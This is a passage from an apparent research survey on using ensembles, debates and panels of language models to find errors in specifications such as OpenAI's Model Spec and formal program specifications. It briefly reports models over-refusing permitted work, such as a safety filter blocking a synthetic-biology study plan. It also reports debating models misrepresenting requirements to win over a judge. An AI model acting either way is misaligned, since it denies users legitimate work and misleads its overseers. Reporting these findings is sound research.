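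The legal case is the clearest, because both rules are firm and neither mentions secret omissions. The last case is weaker because the rule on politeness says what the model *may* do, so a model that declines to give the reassurance breaks neither rule. OpenAI's March 2026 account also says that the document already addresses this tension by calling for politeness without white lies that amount to flattery. In the second case, the word "typically" could allow an exception for code that was already broken. So even a conflict that two people have confirmed can depend on how strictly they read the text.

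The translation case shows how hard it is to keep such a document consistent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August version had just clarified how models should handle false premises. A clearer rule can still conflict with another rule in the document.

### What the search gained from its structure

Xie and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using Claude Opus 5, each with five attempts:

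| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Original text, one section at a time | 10 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, one section at a time | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no structured argument required | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

Requiring a structured argument reduced the reviewers' workload the most. Without it, they had to read 221 reports to find three conflicts, because the surrounding text usually resolved the apparent problem. Grouping by topic also helped, since four of the five confirmed conflicts did not turn up when the model read one section at a time. The difference between three and five confirmed conflicts is too small to mean much. VeriSpec's precision of 38.5% is also uncertain, because five out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to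 68%.

VeriSpec samples one model repeatedly instead of combining different models. The researchers say that GPT-6 Astra gave similar findings at higher cost and that Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests, but they did not measure agreement between models. They also did not use voting to filter the results of the five runs. Reviewers received every conflict that appeared in at least one run, much as teams of human inspectors pool their findings.

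The 160 model calls produced 17 reports of 13 different conflicts. At least nine of the conflicts appeared only once, and at most two could have appeared in three or more of the five runs, so a majority vote across the runs would have removed at least 11. Xie and colleagues state that the number of new conflicts levelled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run. Because so many conflicts appeared only once, more runs or a different model would probably have found others.

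### Unclear rules, different training or deliberate freedom

Two models may answer the same request differently because the rules are unclear, because the models learned the same rules to different degrees, or because the developer left the choice open on purpose. Only unclear rules are a reason to fix the text.

OpenAI's own tests show how much training affects compliance. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to measure several models against one version of the Model Spec. An automatic grader judged 72% of GPT-4o's answers compliant, 80% of o3's and 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's. All the models were measured against the same text, so its clarity alone cannot explain these gaps. Part of the difference arose because the document had changed since the older models were trained, but Guo and Wolfe also see a real improvement in the models. GPT-4o and o3 were among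 the five models that Zhang and colleagues compared.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing OpenAI's models with each other, since models from other companies were never meant to follow the Model Spec. But the five models still differed in size, age and ability to reason. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders also do not know which version of the document OpenAI used to train each model. In the stress test, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often differed on biology because Opus had an additional safety filter, not because the rules were unclear. The filter blocked even a study plan for synthetic biology.

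Training can also hide defects in the rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals violated the rule to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, but refusing seemed to follow from the rules on factual accuracy. If those rules do conflict, a search for disagreement between models would have missed the conflict, because every model resolved it the same way.

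It is harder for outsiders to tell when a specification deliberately leaves a choice to the model. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges accepted every answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification lacks the detail to distinguish better answers from worse ones. OpenAI might agree, since it says specific guidance should reduce variation across similar prompts, or it might regard this as a matter for the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not ask OpenAI which view it holds.

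VeriSpec avoids the question of training because it compares rules instead of answers. It also partly allows for deliberate freedom by requiring the model to consider exceptions and examples before reporting a conflict. But it searches only for contradictions, so it can miss a vague rule that doesn't contradict any other. Xie and colleagues reported their five confirmed conflicts to OpenAI, which responded positively and began internal discussions. This is the closest either study came to checking a finding against the developer's intent, although OpenAI has not said which of the five it considers errors.

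Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by clarifying a disputed passage, showing the old and new versions to the same models, and checking whether their answers or verdicts agree more under the new one. If they do, the old wording caused at least part of the disagreement. SpecFix uses a similar test for programming tasks, but neither of these studies tried it. The developer would still have to approve the new wording, as with VERIMED's rewrites.

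Guo and Wolfe already have some of the material for such a test. Each of their prompts comes with a short note, checked by people at OpenAI, on what compliance means in that case. If a judge reaches the intended verdict only with the note, either it misread the document or a passage in the document does not convey the intent. Comparing verdicts with and without the notes would show where this happens, but Guo and Wolfe leave that for future work.

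## Debate between models over software requirements

In a debate, the models in an ensemble read one another's answers and can revise their own before the final decision. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of such methods in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. They count an exchange as a debate only if at least two AI agents work on the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. One-way feedback does not count, so AutoReSpec would not qualify, because its second model only repairs what the first passes to it.

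Discussion can correct a mistake that a vote would accept. Suppose three members formalize the list task from HumanEval, and two wrongly allow −1 for every list. In a debate, the third member can point out that a program could then return −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the others may correct their formulas. But the third member may instead give in to the majority, which makes the wrong answer unanimous without any new evidence. Agreement after a debate can therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than the same agreement between members who never saw each other's work.

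### What discussion adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and everyday reasoning. They tried three ways of organizing the debate, each with two, three or five rounds.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
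|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Plurality vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the vote's lead over the best debate comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and the best debate both average about 73%. Discussion added little or nothing to a vote that used much less computation, but the results do not show that it usually does harm.

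Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each member of the debate gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. For each answer it reads from another member, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose a member has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from members that are equally accurate. On average three are right, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the member is still right 60% of the time. Accuracy can rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it does not change.

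This result depends on members giving right and wrong answers equal influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate helps on average if members report their confidence, tend to be more confident when they are right, and take each other's confidence into account. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutral result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under other conditions. Although none of these studies tested it, debate may work better for specifications, because a solver can check a counterexample such as [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], so a good argument need not depend on how many members make it.

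### Independent drafts and longer discussions

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for ending a debate. Three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert, answered questions from six datasets. Under the three consensus rules, the copies revised an answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted, for example by ranking the proposed answers. Both kinds of rule involve discussion, so the study does not compare debate with independent votes.

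With the smaller version of Llama 3, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 percentage points on three knowledge tests, but voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. Voting's lead was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The best rule for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another, and none of the six tasks resembles writing a specification.

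More rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA. The researchers tested one to ten rounds on this dataset only, and accuracy rose sharply at the tenth, so this is weak evidence that long discussions lower accuracy.

The case for independent first drafts is somewhat stronger. Members tended to polish the first answer they saw instead of proposing their own. Requiring each member to write a draft before the discussion raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points, and letting members see one another's latest solutions without discussing them raised it by 7.4. On the same benchmark, members challenged the final answer 60% less often when they saw the discussion than when they saw only the answer. The teams in the N-fold inspection experiments avoided this problem by inspecting the requirements separately.

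### Sorting 621 requirements

Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, found no earlier use of debate on software requirements and ran a first test. The task was to sort requirements into functional ones, which state what a system does, and non-functional ones, which state qualities such as speed or security. It did not involve finding errors in the requirements. The test used the 621 labelled requirements of the PROMISE dataset, 253 functional and 368 non-functional.

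GPT-4o acted as both debaters and the judge. One debater always argued that the requirement was functional and the other that it was non-functional, and then the judge decided. In the simpler version, the judge read one argument from each side. In the other, the debaters also replied to each other before the judge decided.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.6% | 0.16 million | €0.43 | 1.9 hours |
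| Two arguments and a judge | 81.6% | 1.52 million | €6.98 | 6.4 hours |
| Same, with one round of replies | 82.5% | 3.04 million | €14.41 | 12.8 hours |

Nearly all of the improvement came before the debaters had read each other's arguments. The middle version is not a debate by the definition in the later survey, which comes from the same research group. The replies doubled the cost and added five correct labels out of 621. Even if they had corrected five labels and introduced no errors, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oriol and colleagues compared each version with the single model but did not test the two versions against each other.

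The gain from the opening arguments is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The single model labelled 39% of the non-functional requirements as functional, and the judge reduced this to 28%. Seeing arguments for both sides may have helped the judge. But this version also used more than nine times as many tokens, and the experiment did not include a vote among several ordinary answers that used a similar number of tokens in total.

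The result provides little evidence about specification errors. A requirement that a dialysis machine sound an alarm at 43°C is functional whether or not 43°C is the right limit, so a model could classify every requirement correctly without detecting any that were wrong.

### Negotiating between safety and speed

In *QUARE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) used debate to write requirements. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini represented safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (security and privacy) and responsibility (ethics and compliance). Each copy read a short description of a project and drafted requirements for its own concern. The system then flagged pairs of requirements with similar wording, and a model decided whether they duplicated each other or conflicted. The copies had up to three rounds of proposals, criticism and revision to settle each conflict.

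In one example, a self-driving car has to combine data from its sensors. The safety agent set a limit of 500 milliseconds to allow for thorough checks, and the efficiency agent set a limit of 30. A system that finishes in 30 milliseconds would satisfy both limits, but the thorough checks may take longer than that.

After three rounds, the agents agreed on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and handles at least 99% of cases, and a thorough path that takes at most 500 milliseconds and runs in the background. Meanwhile, the car plans with the fast result, which may be good engineering but lets it act before the thorough check is complete. Whether that is acceptable depends on the intent, and agreement between two roles played by the same model cannot settle it.

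Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. They compared it with their own reconstructions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, which also divide the work among several agents. One language model judged the coverage of standards, and another rated quality from 1 to 5. Two people rated a sample of 74 requirements on the same scale.

| Measure | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
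|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses of relevant standards at least partly met | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Meaning preserved since the first drafts | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Logical consistency | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Verifiability, model judge | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.97 |
| Verifiability, human judges | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Feasibility, model judge | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.97 |
| Feasibility, human judges | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

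These measures can all be high when a specification is wrong. The measure of preserved meaning compares the requirements with the agents' own first drafts, so an error that survives from a draft raises the score. The model's ratings also call for caution, because QUARE's lead on feasibility shrank from 1.24 points to 0.03 when people did the judging. The judging model may favor features that models tend to produce, such as explicit numbers and references to standards.

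According to the ablation, negotiation between QUARE's agents contributed almost nothing to its scores. The requirements were the same before and after the negotiation, because it only records conflicts and proposed solutions, and a later step changes the text. QUARE wrote an average of 35 requirements per project, compared with 14 for a single agent, but this increase came from dividing the concerns among five agents.

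Cheng and colleagues attribute the high coverage of standards to a final step, absent from both rivals, that looks up the relevant clauses. But they report that this step leaves the requirements unchanged. The step may have improved the score by linking requirements to clauses rather than by improving the requirements.

The negotiation might still help find conflicts that people should settle. QUARE resolved 25% of the conflicts it flagged, compared with 67% for MARE, but it flagged 3.2 times as many. It therefore resolved about a fifth more conflicts in total and left many others on record for a person to review. The study does not report how many of the flagged conflicts were real.

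### Formal rules for settling an argument

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, kept most of this system but added formal rules for deciding which proposals survive. The rules come from a theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Each proposal, criticism or revision is an argument, and some arguments attack others. The rules accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers. Applied to the sensor example, they give this result:

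| Argument | Attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety proposes a limit of 500 milliseconds | – | Yes |
| 2. Efficiency objects and demands 30 | 1 | No |
| 3. Safety proposes a fast and a thorough path | 1, 2 | No |
| 4. Efficiency demands that the thorough path run in the background | 3 | No |
| 5. Safety proposes the final design | 3, 4 | Yes |
| 6. Efficiency agrees | 2 | Yes |

No argument attacks arguments 5 and 6, so both are accepted under the rules. Together they defeat arguments 2, 3 and 4, which leaves argument 1 with no surviving attacker. The original limit is therefore accepted too, although the safety agent has replaced it twice. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a record of the original aim and merge it with the final design in the next step. An argument can thus be accepted under these rules even if it is incorrect or out of date.

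Without the formal rules, the system did as well or better on most measures of the requirements. Coverage of standards was 98.2% without them and 84.7% with them, although the difference was not statistically significant. Preserved meaning was 94.9% either way. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to the stricter acceptance test, which can discard the only proposal that addresses a clause. The rules also raised the average running time from 55 to 140 seconds.

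The formal rules add an explanation for the requirements. Three raters scored how well the system justified 21 requirements, and their scores averaged 4.32 out of 5 with the rules and 3.07 without them. But they saw the record of the arguments only for the version with the rules. For the other version, they saw just the final list, which contains little justification. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other, and the system could trace only 41% of the accepted requirements fully back to their origin.

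A record of this kind could help a reviewer find where a requirement departed from the intent. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and they state that they did not evaluate whether the accepted requirements were correct for their applications.

### Debates about actual errors

The closest evidence on finding errors comes from outside requirements engineering. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for mistakes in other models' answers. One of the three tasks was to decide whether a generated maths problem met all its stated requirements. This resembles checking a formalization against a text, although the debaters could assume the requirements were correct.

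The members had useful differences to discuss. If a perfect judge had sided with whichever member was right, the pairs would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than their better member. How much of this potential they achieved depended on the instructions:

- **Opposing sides.** When each member had to defend a fixed position, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below their better member on a measure that mainly rewards finding errors. Debaters misrepresented the requirements and overstated their case to win over the judge.
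- **Seeking agreement.** This helped only when the two members were about equally good. Otherwise the stronger member often abandoned a correct judgement, and the result was close to the average of the two.
- **Collaboration.** Members had to add missing evidence, admit when the other was right and support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the source. Only this form did better on average than the stronger member alone, and it also beat voting with the same number of tokens.

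Chen and colleagues designed the collaborative form themselves, so an independent test would be valuable. But their results suggest that a debate about a specification should reward evidence, such as its exact wording or a counterexample, and should not push debaters to win or agree. Oriol and colleagues also assigned debaters fixed sides, and accuracy rose, so the effect of such roles probably depends on the task.

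This experiment is also unusual in using different models. In 81.5% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed, all the members of a debate ran on the same model. They found that researchers mostly follow the same few designs by convention and rarely report accuracy together with cost. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field has no principled basis for knowing which kinds of debate work, when and why.

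There is even less evidence about specification errors. Oriol and colleagues measured the sorting of requirements, while *QUARE* and *ArgRE* mostly measured the quality of documents and explanations. A direct test could use a document with known errors, such as the railway requirements with 99 planted ones. One group of models would debate the document, while the models in another group would inspect it separately, using the same total number of tokens, and pool their findings. Counting the errors found, the false alarms and the correct findings that models abandoned during the debate would show whether debate works better than separate inspection.

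## Panels of models as reviewers

Models can also review an existing specification. A panel is an ensemble whose members each judge the same specification, usually by answering whether it matches the text. Reviewing may be easier than writing, but disagreement is a weaker sign of errors, because two reviewers that wrongly approve a specification give the same answer.

### Judging specifications against executable tests

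Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires knowing which specifications are wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* finds this out by running them. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. For each task, an agent writes a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the right outputs. The researchers extended Verus so that it can turn these logical conditions into ordinary code and try them on concrete cases, about 234 per task:

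| Test case | The specification should | A failure means the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept it | Too strong |
| Invalid input | Reject it | Too weak |
| Valid input with a right output | Accept it | Too strong |
| Valid input with a wrong output | Reject it | Too weak |

Many of the cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. A hack that Codeforces rejects as invalid becomes an invalid input for the tests. If the hack is valid, the attacked program's output serves as a right or wrong answer.

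A specification has to pass every test. The frontier models achieved this on more than half of the tasks, but three open-weight models did so on only 21.5% to 25.5%. If the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 57.8%, so many of its specifications failed only because they were too weak. In one task, a program has to pair up numbers so that the two in each pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6.

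Mistakes in specifications often arose in formalizing the problem rather than in understanding it. When asked for a Python program instead, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 tasks for which it had written a wrong specification. A reviewer with the same knowledge might therefore notice the error.

The researchers tested this with one judge, not a panel. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, with the problem text and a few official tests to help:

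| Judge's verdict | Specifications that passed the tests | Specifications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 310 | 49 |
| Rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 wrong specifications, or 26%. It was still useful, because the share of wrong specifications fell from 36% before the review to 14% among those it approved. Some of the 26 rejections may have been justified, since tests can miss errors too.

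If three judges each missed 26% of the wrong specifications independently, a majority vote would miss about 16%. Requiring all three judges to approve a specification would reduce the misses to less than 2%, but it would also reject about 21% of the correct specifications, compared with 8% for a single judge. If all three missed the same specifications, any voting rule would still miss 26%. Testing several judges on these 527 specifications would show where a real panel falls between these extremes.

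A reliable reviewer could also choose among several candidate specifications. At least one of the three strongest models wrote a correct specification for 486 tasks, compared with 452 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The potential gain from repeated sampling was even larger. GPT-5.3-Codex solved between 325 and 336 tasks in each of three runs, but across the runs it solved 439 at least once and only 202 every time.

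### What a second judge adds

The closest evidence on using two different models as reviewers comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), eight systems translated up to 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation passed only if both gave it at least 9.

Gemini approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved, so the second judge changed the outcome for only 17. We would expect high agreement if most of the approvals were correct, and a human check suggests that they were. An expert examined a random sample of 72 translations by one system that GPT-5.2 had approved. Gemini had approved 70 of them, and the expert confirmed 67 of those 70. GPT-5.2 had therefore wrongly approved between three and five translations, of which Gemini rejected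 at most two. In another sample, three human reviewers confirmed 44 of the two judges' 46 approvals by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues warn that the judges' agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models make correlated errors.

The judges' rejections were less reliable, and they become even less so as the writers improve. GPT-5.2, judging without Gemini, later graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and rejected 54 that compiled. A further review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only four of them. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean provides some independent support, since it proved nine pairs of translations equivalent where GPT-5.2 had given the two translations different grades.

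Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard formula. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge approves, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

In *Verus-SpecGym*, 36% of the specifications were wrong, and 85% of the judge's rejections were justified. If the same judge reviewed a set in which only 5% were wrong, about 34% of its rejections would be justified. If three such judges made independent errors and one objection was enough to reject a specification, the figure would be about 19%. Adding judges under this rule catches more errors but also gives people more false alarms to sort through.

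### Showing the reviewers different things

Amster and colleagues divide the review between two models instead of adding votes. A judge that has just read "remove the front element" may interpret the formula as doing that even when it doesn't. One model therefore restates the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement. A second model compares the restatement with the requirement without seeing the formal specification. In one Dafny example, the first model's restatement described the result as containing every element except the last, which made the error plain.

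The test used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal specifications. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on correct specifications and the accuracy on incorrect ones. The hints listed typical mistakes and harmless differences in wording.

| Reviewer | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with hints | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
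| Claude Haiku 4.5 restates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with hints | 95.6% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 95.6% |

The division of labour helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all four languages, mostly by reducing false alarms, although on Lean the share of wrong specifications caught fell from 96% to 88%. Hiding the requirement from the first model raised the share of wrong specifications the pair caught by 6 to 9 percentage points.

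But a stronger judge working alone did better than the pair. A version of the two-step method, in which the judge also saw the formal specification, changed Gemini's score by less than a point. Most of the wrong specifications in this test contained planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, in which restating the formula did worse than judging it directly.

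### How often two models make the same mistake

The large measurements of shared error come from tasks that don't involve specifications, mostly answering multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 71 models from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

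When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Part of this excess probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could identify only on Hugging Face, added about 8 more points. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models, with other factors equal. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points. More accurate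 models, which are the most desirable for a panel, therefore tend to share more of their mistakes, even if they come from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A reviewer of specifications could fail the same way if it shares the writer's misreading.

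### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each judged 1,000 items from each of several datasets. In two of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which slightly resembles comparing a requirement with a restated specification. For three of the datasets, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

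Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. If k judges vote and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Every vote counts in full when the judges' errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but the judges together count as one vote when they err on exactly the same items (φ = 1). On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

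| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have scored about 94% on the first dataset, according to Kohli's simulation. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting the votes by the judges' accuracy barely helped.

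Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. On the first dataset, the panel was wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 37% of the others. But if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

The number of effective votes is low partly because many of the items divided the human annotators. A model that disagrees with the human majority on such an item may be giving a defensible reading rather than making an error. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the number of effective votes from the nine judges rose to only 2.67.

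### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 15 models also did worse than its best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 legal questions with four options each. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability answered more alike than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

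At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' combined knowledge covers the answers but that voting cannot recover them. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The vote did better than the average member, which scored about 75%, and worse than only four of the 15. It is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tell which model is best. Reviewers of specifications often cannot, because finding the best judge requires specifications with known errors.

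### Choosing members whose errors differ

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) presents a method meant to choose a better panel from a pool of 12 or 13 models. The method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers add the most information about the correct answer to what the chosen members already provide. This differs from simply looking for low correlation. On one test, a method that concentrated on avoiding redundant answers picked Llama 3.1 8B as its second member because its answers were unusual, although only 66% of them were right.

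The gains were small. On true-or-false medical questions, a panel of five models chosen by the new method got 16.3% wrong, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The best single model got about 17% wrong in a representative run. On general-knowledge questions, the corresponding panels of six got 14.1% and 14.9% wrong, respectively.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that correlated errors impose a limit that more members cannot remove. They assume that all members have the same error rate ε and that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, links their mistakes with strength ρ. As the panel grows, its error rate approaches

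Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ρ = 0.55, the average on the medical questions, and members that err 20% of the time, the limit is about 13%.

Choosing a panel also requires labelled examples. The researchers used about 6,700 medical questions with known answers to choose each panel and learn how to combine its votes. Few teams have thousands of specifications with known verdicts, and correlations measured on one kind of specification may not hold for another.

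### A different kind of judge

If ordinary language models share too many errors, a panel could include a judge with another design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The comparison covers 5,003 judgements, such as whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. These judgements are more like specification review than exam questions are, because the judge compares a text with a stated standard.

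The decision models were much cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but they were wrong on largely the same cases. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident on graded scales, the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas independent errors would have given about 50%. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

A common remedy is to let the cheap judge decide when it is confident and send the other cases to a language model. With the three language models above as the second stage, this method gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Pooling the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone.

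"Wrong" here means different from the human ratings, and the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that the raters did not. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The Decider also differs less from the other judges than its design suggests, because it is a Qwen language model with further training, and an OpenAI model labelled some of its training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that future decision models should be designed to succeed where language models fail.

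### From fixed answers to specifications

These measurements apply more directly to reviewing specifications than to writing them. Kim and colleagues found that two wrong answers matched 42% to 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues found that wrong specifications matched less often, 10% to 25% of the time, even though a single model wrote all of the specifications.

Kohli's data show that even a little variety can help. On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those they split between the two possible wrong answers, which would have warned an observer. Having several models write their own specifications and comparing these with the one under review might therefore reveal errors that a vote on "correct or incorrect" would hide. The drawback is more disagreement over correct specifications, especially where a solver cannot complete the comparison.

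However, panel members can give different answers without being independent. Some of the contest programs, for example, failed in different ways because of the same misunderstanding. The exact figures from exams and essays are therefore a poor guide to how many effective votes a panel would have on specifications.

Reviewers can also give counterexamples with their verdicts. A judge that rejects the pairing specification could offer 3 and 6, and a program could confirm that the specification accepts them. One such case should outweigh any number of approvals, since all that remains is to check whether the intent allows it. This would make false alarms easier to dismiss, but it cannot help when every reviewer misses the error. The hacks in *Verus-SpecGym* are counterexamples of this kind, written by people. The researchers valued them partly because Sinha, Goel and colleagues had found in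 2025 that models struggled to produce counterexamples to almost correct programs.
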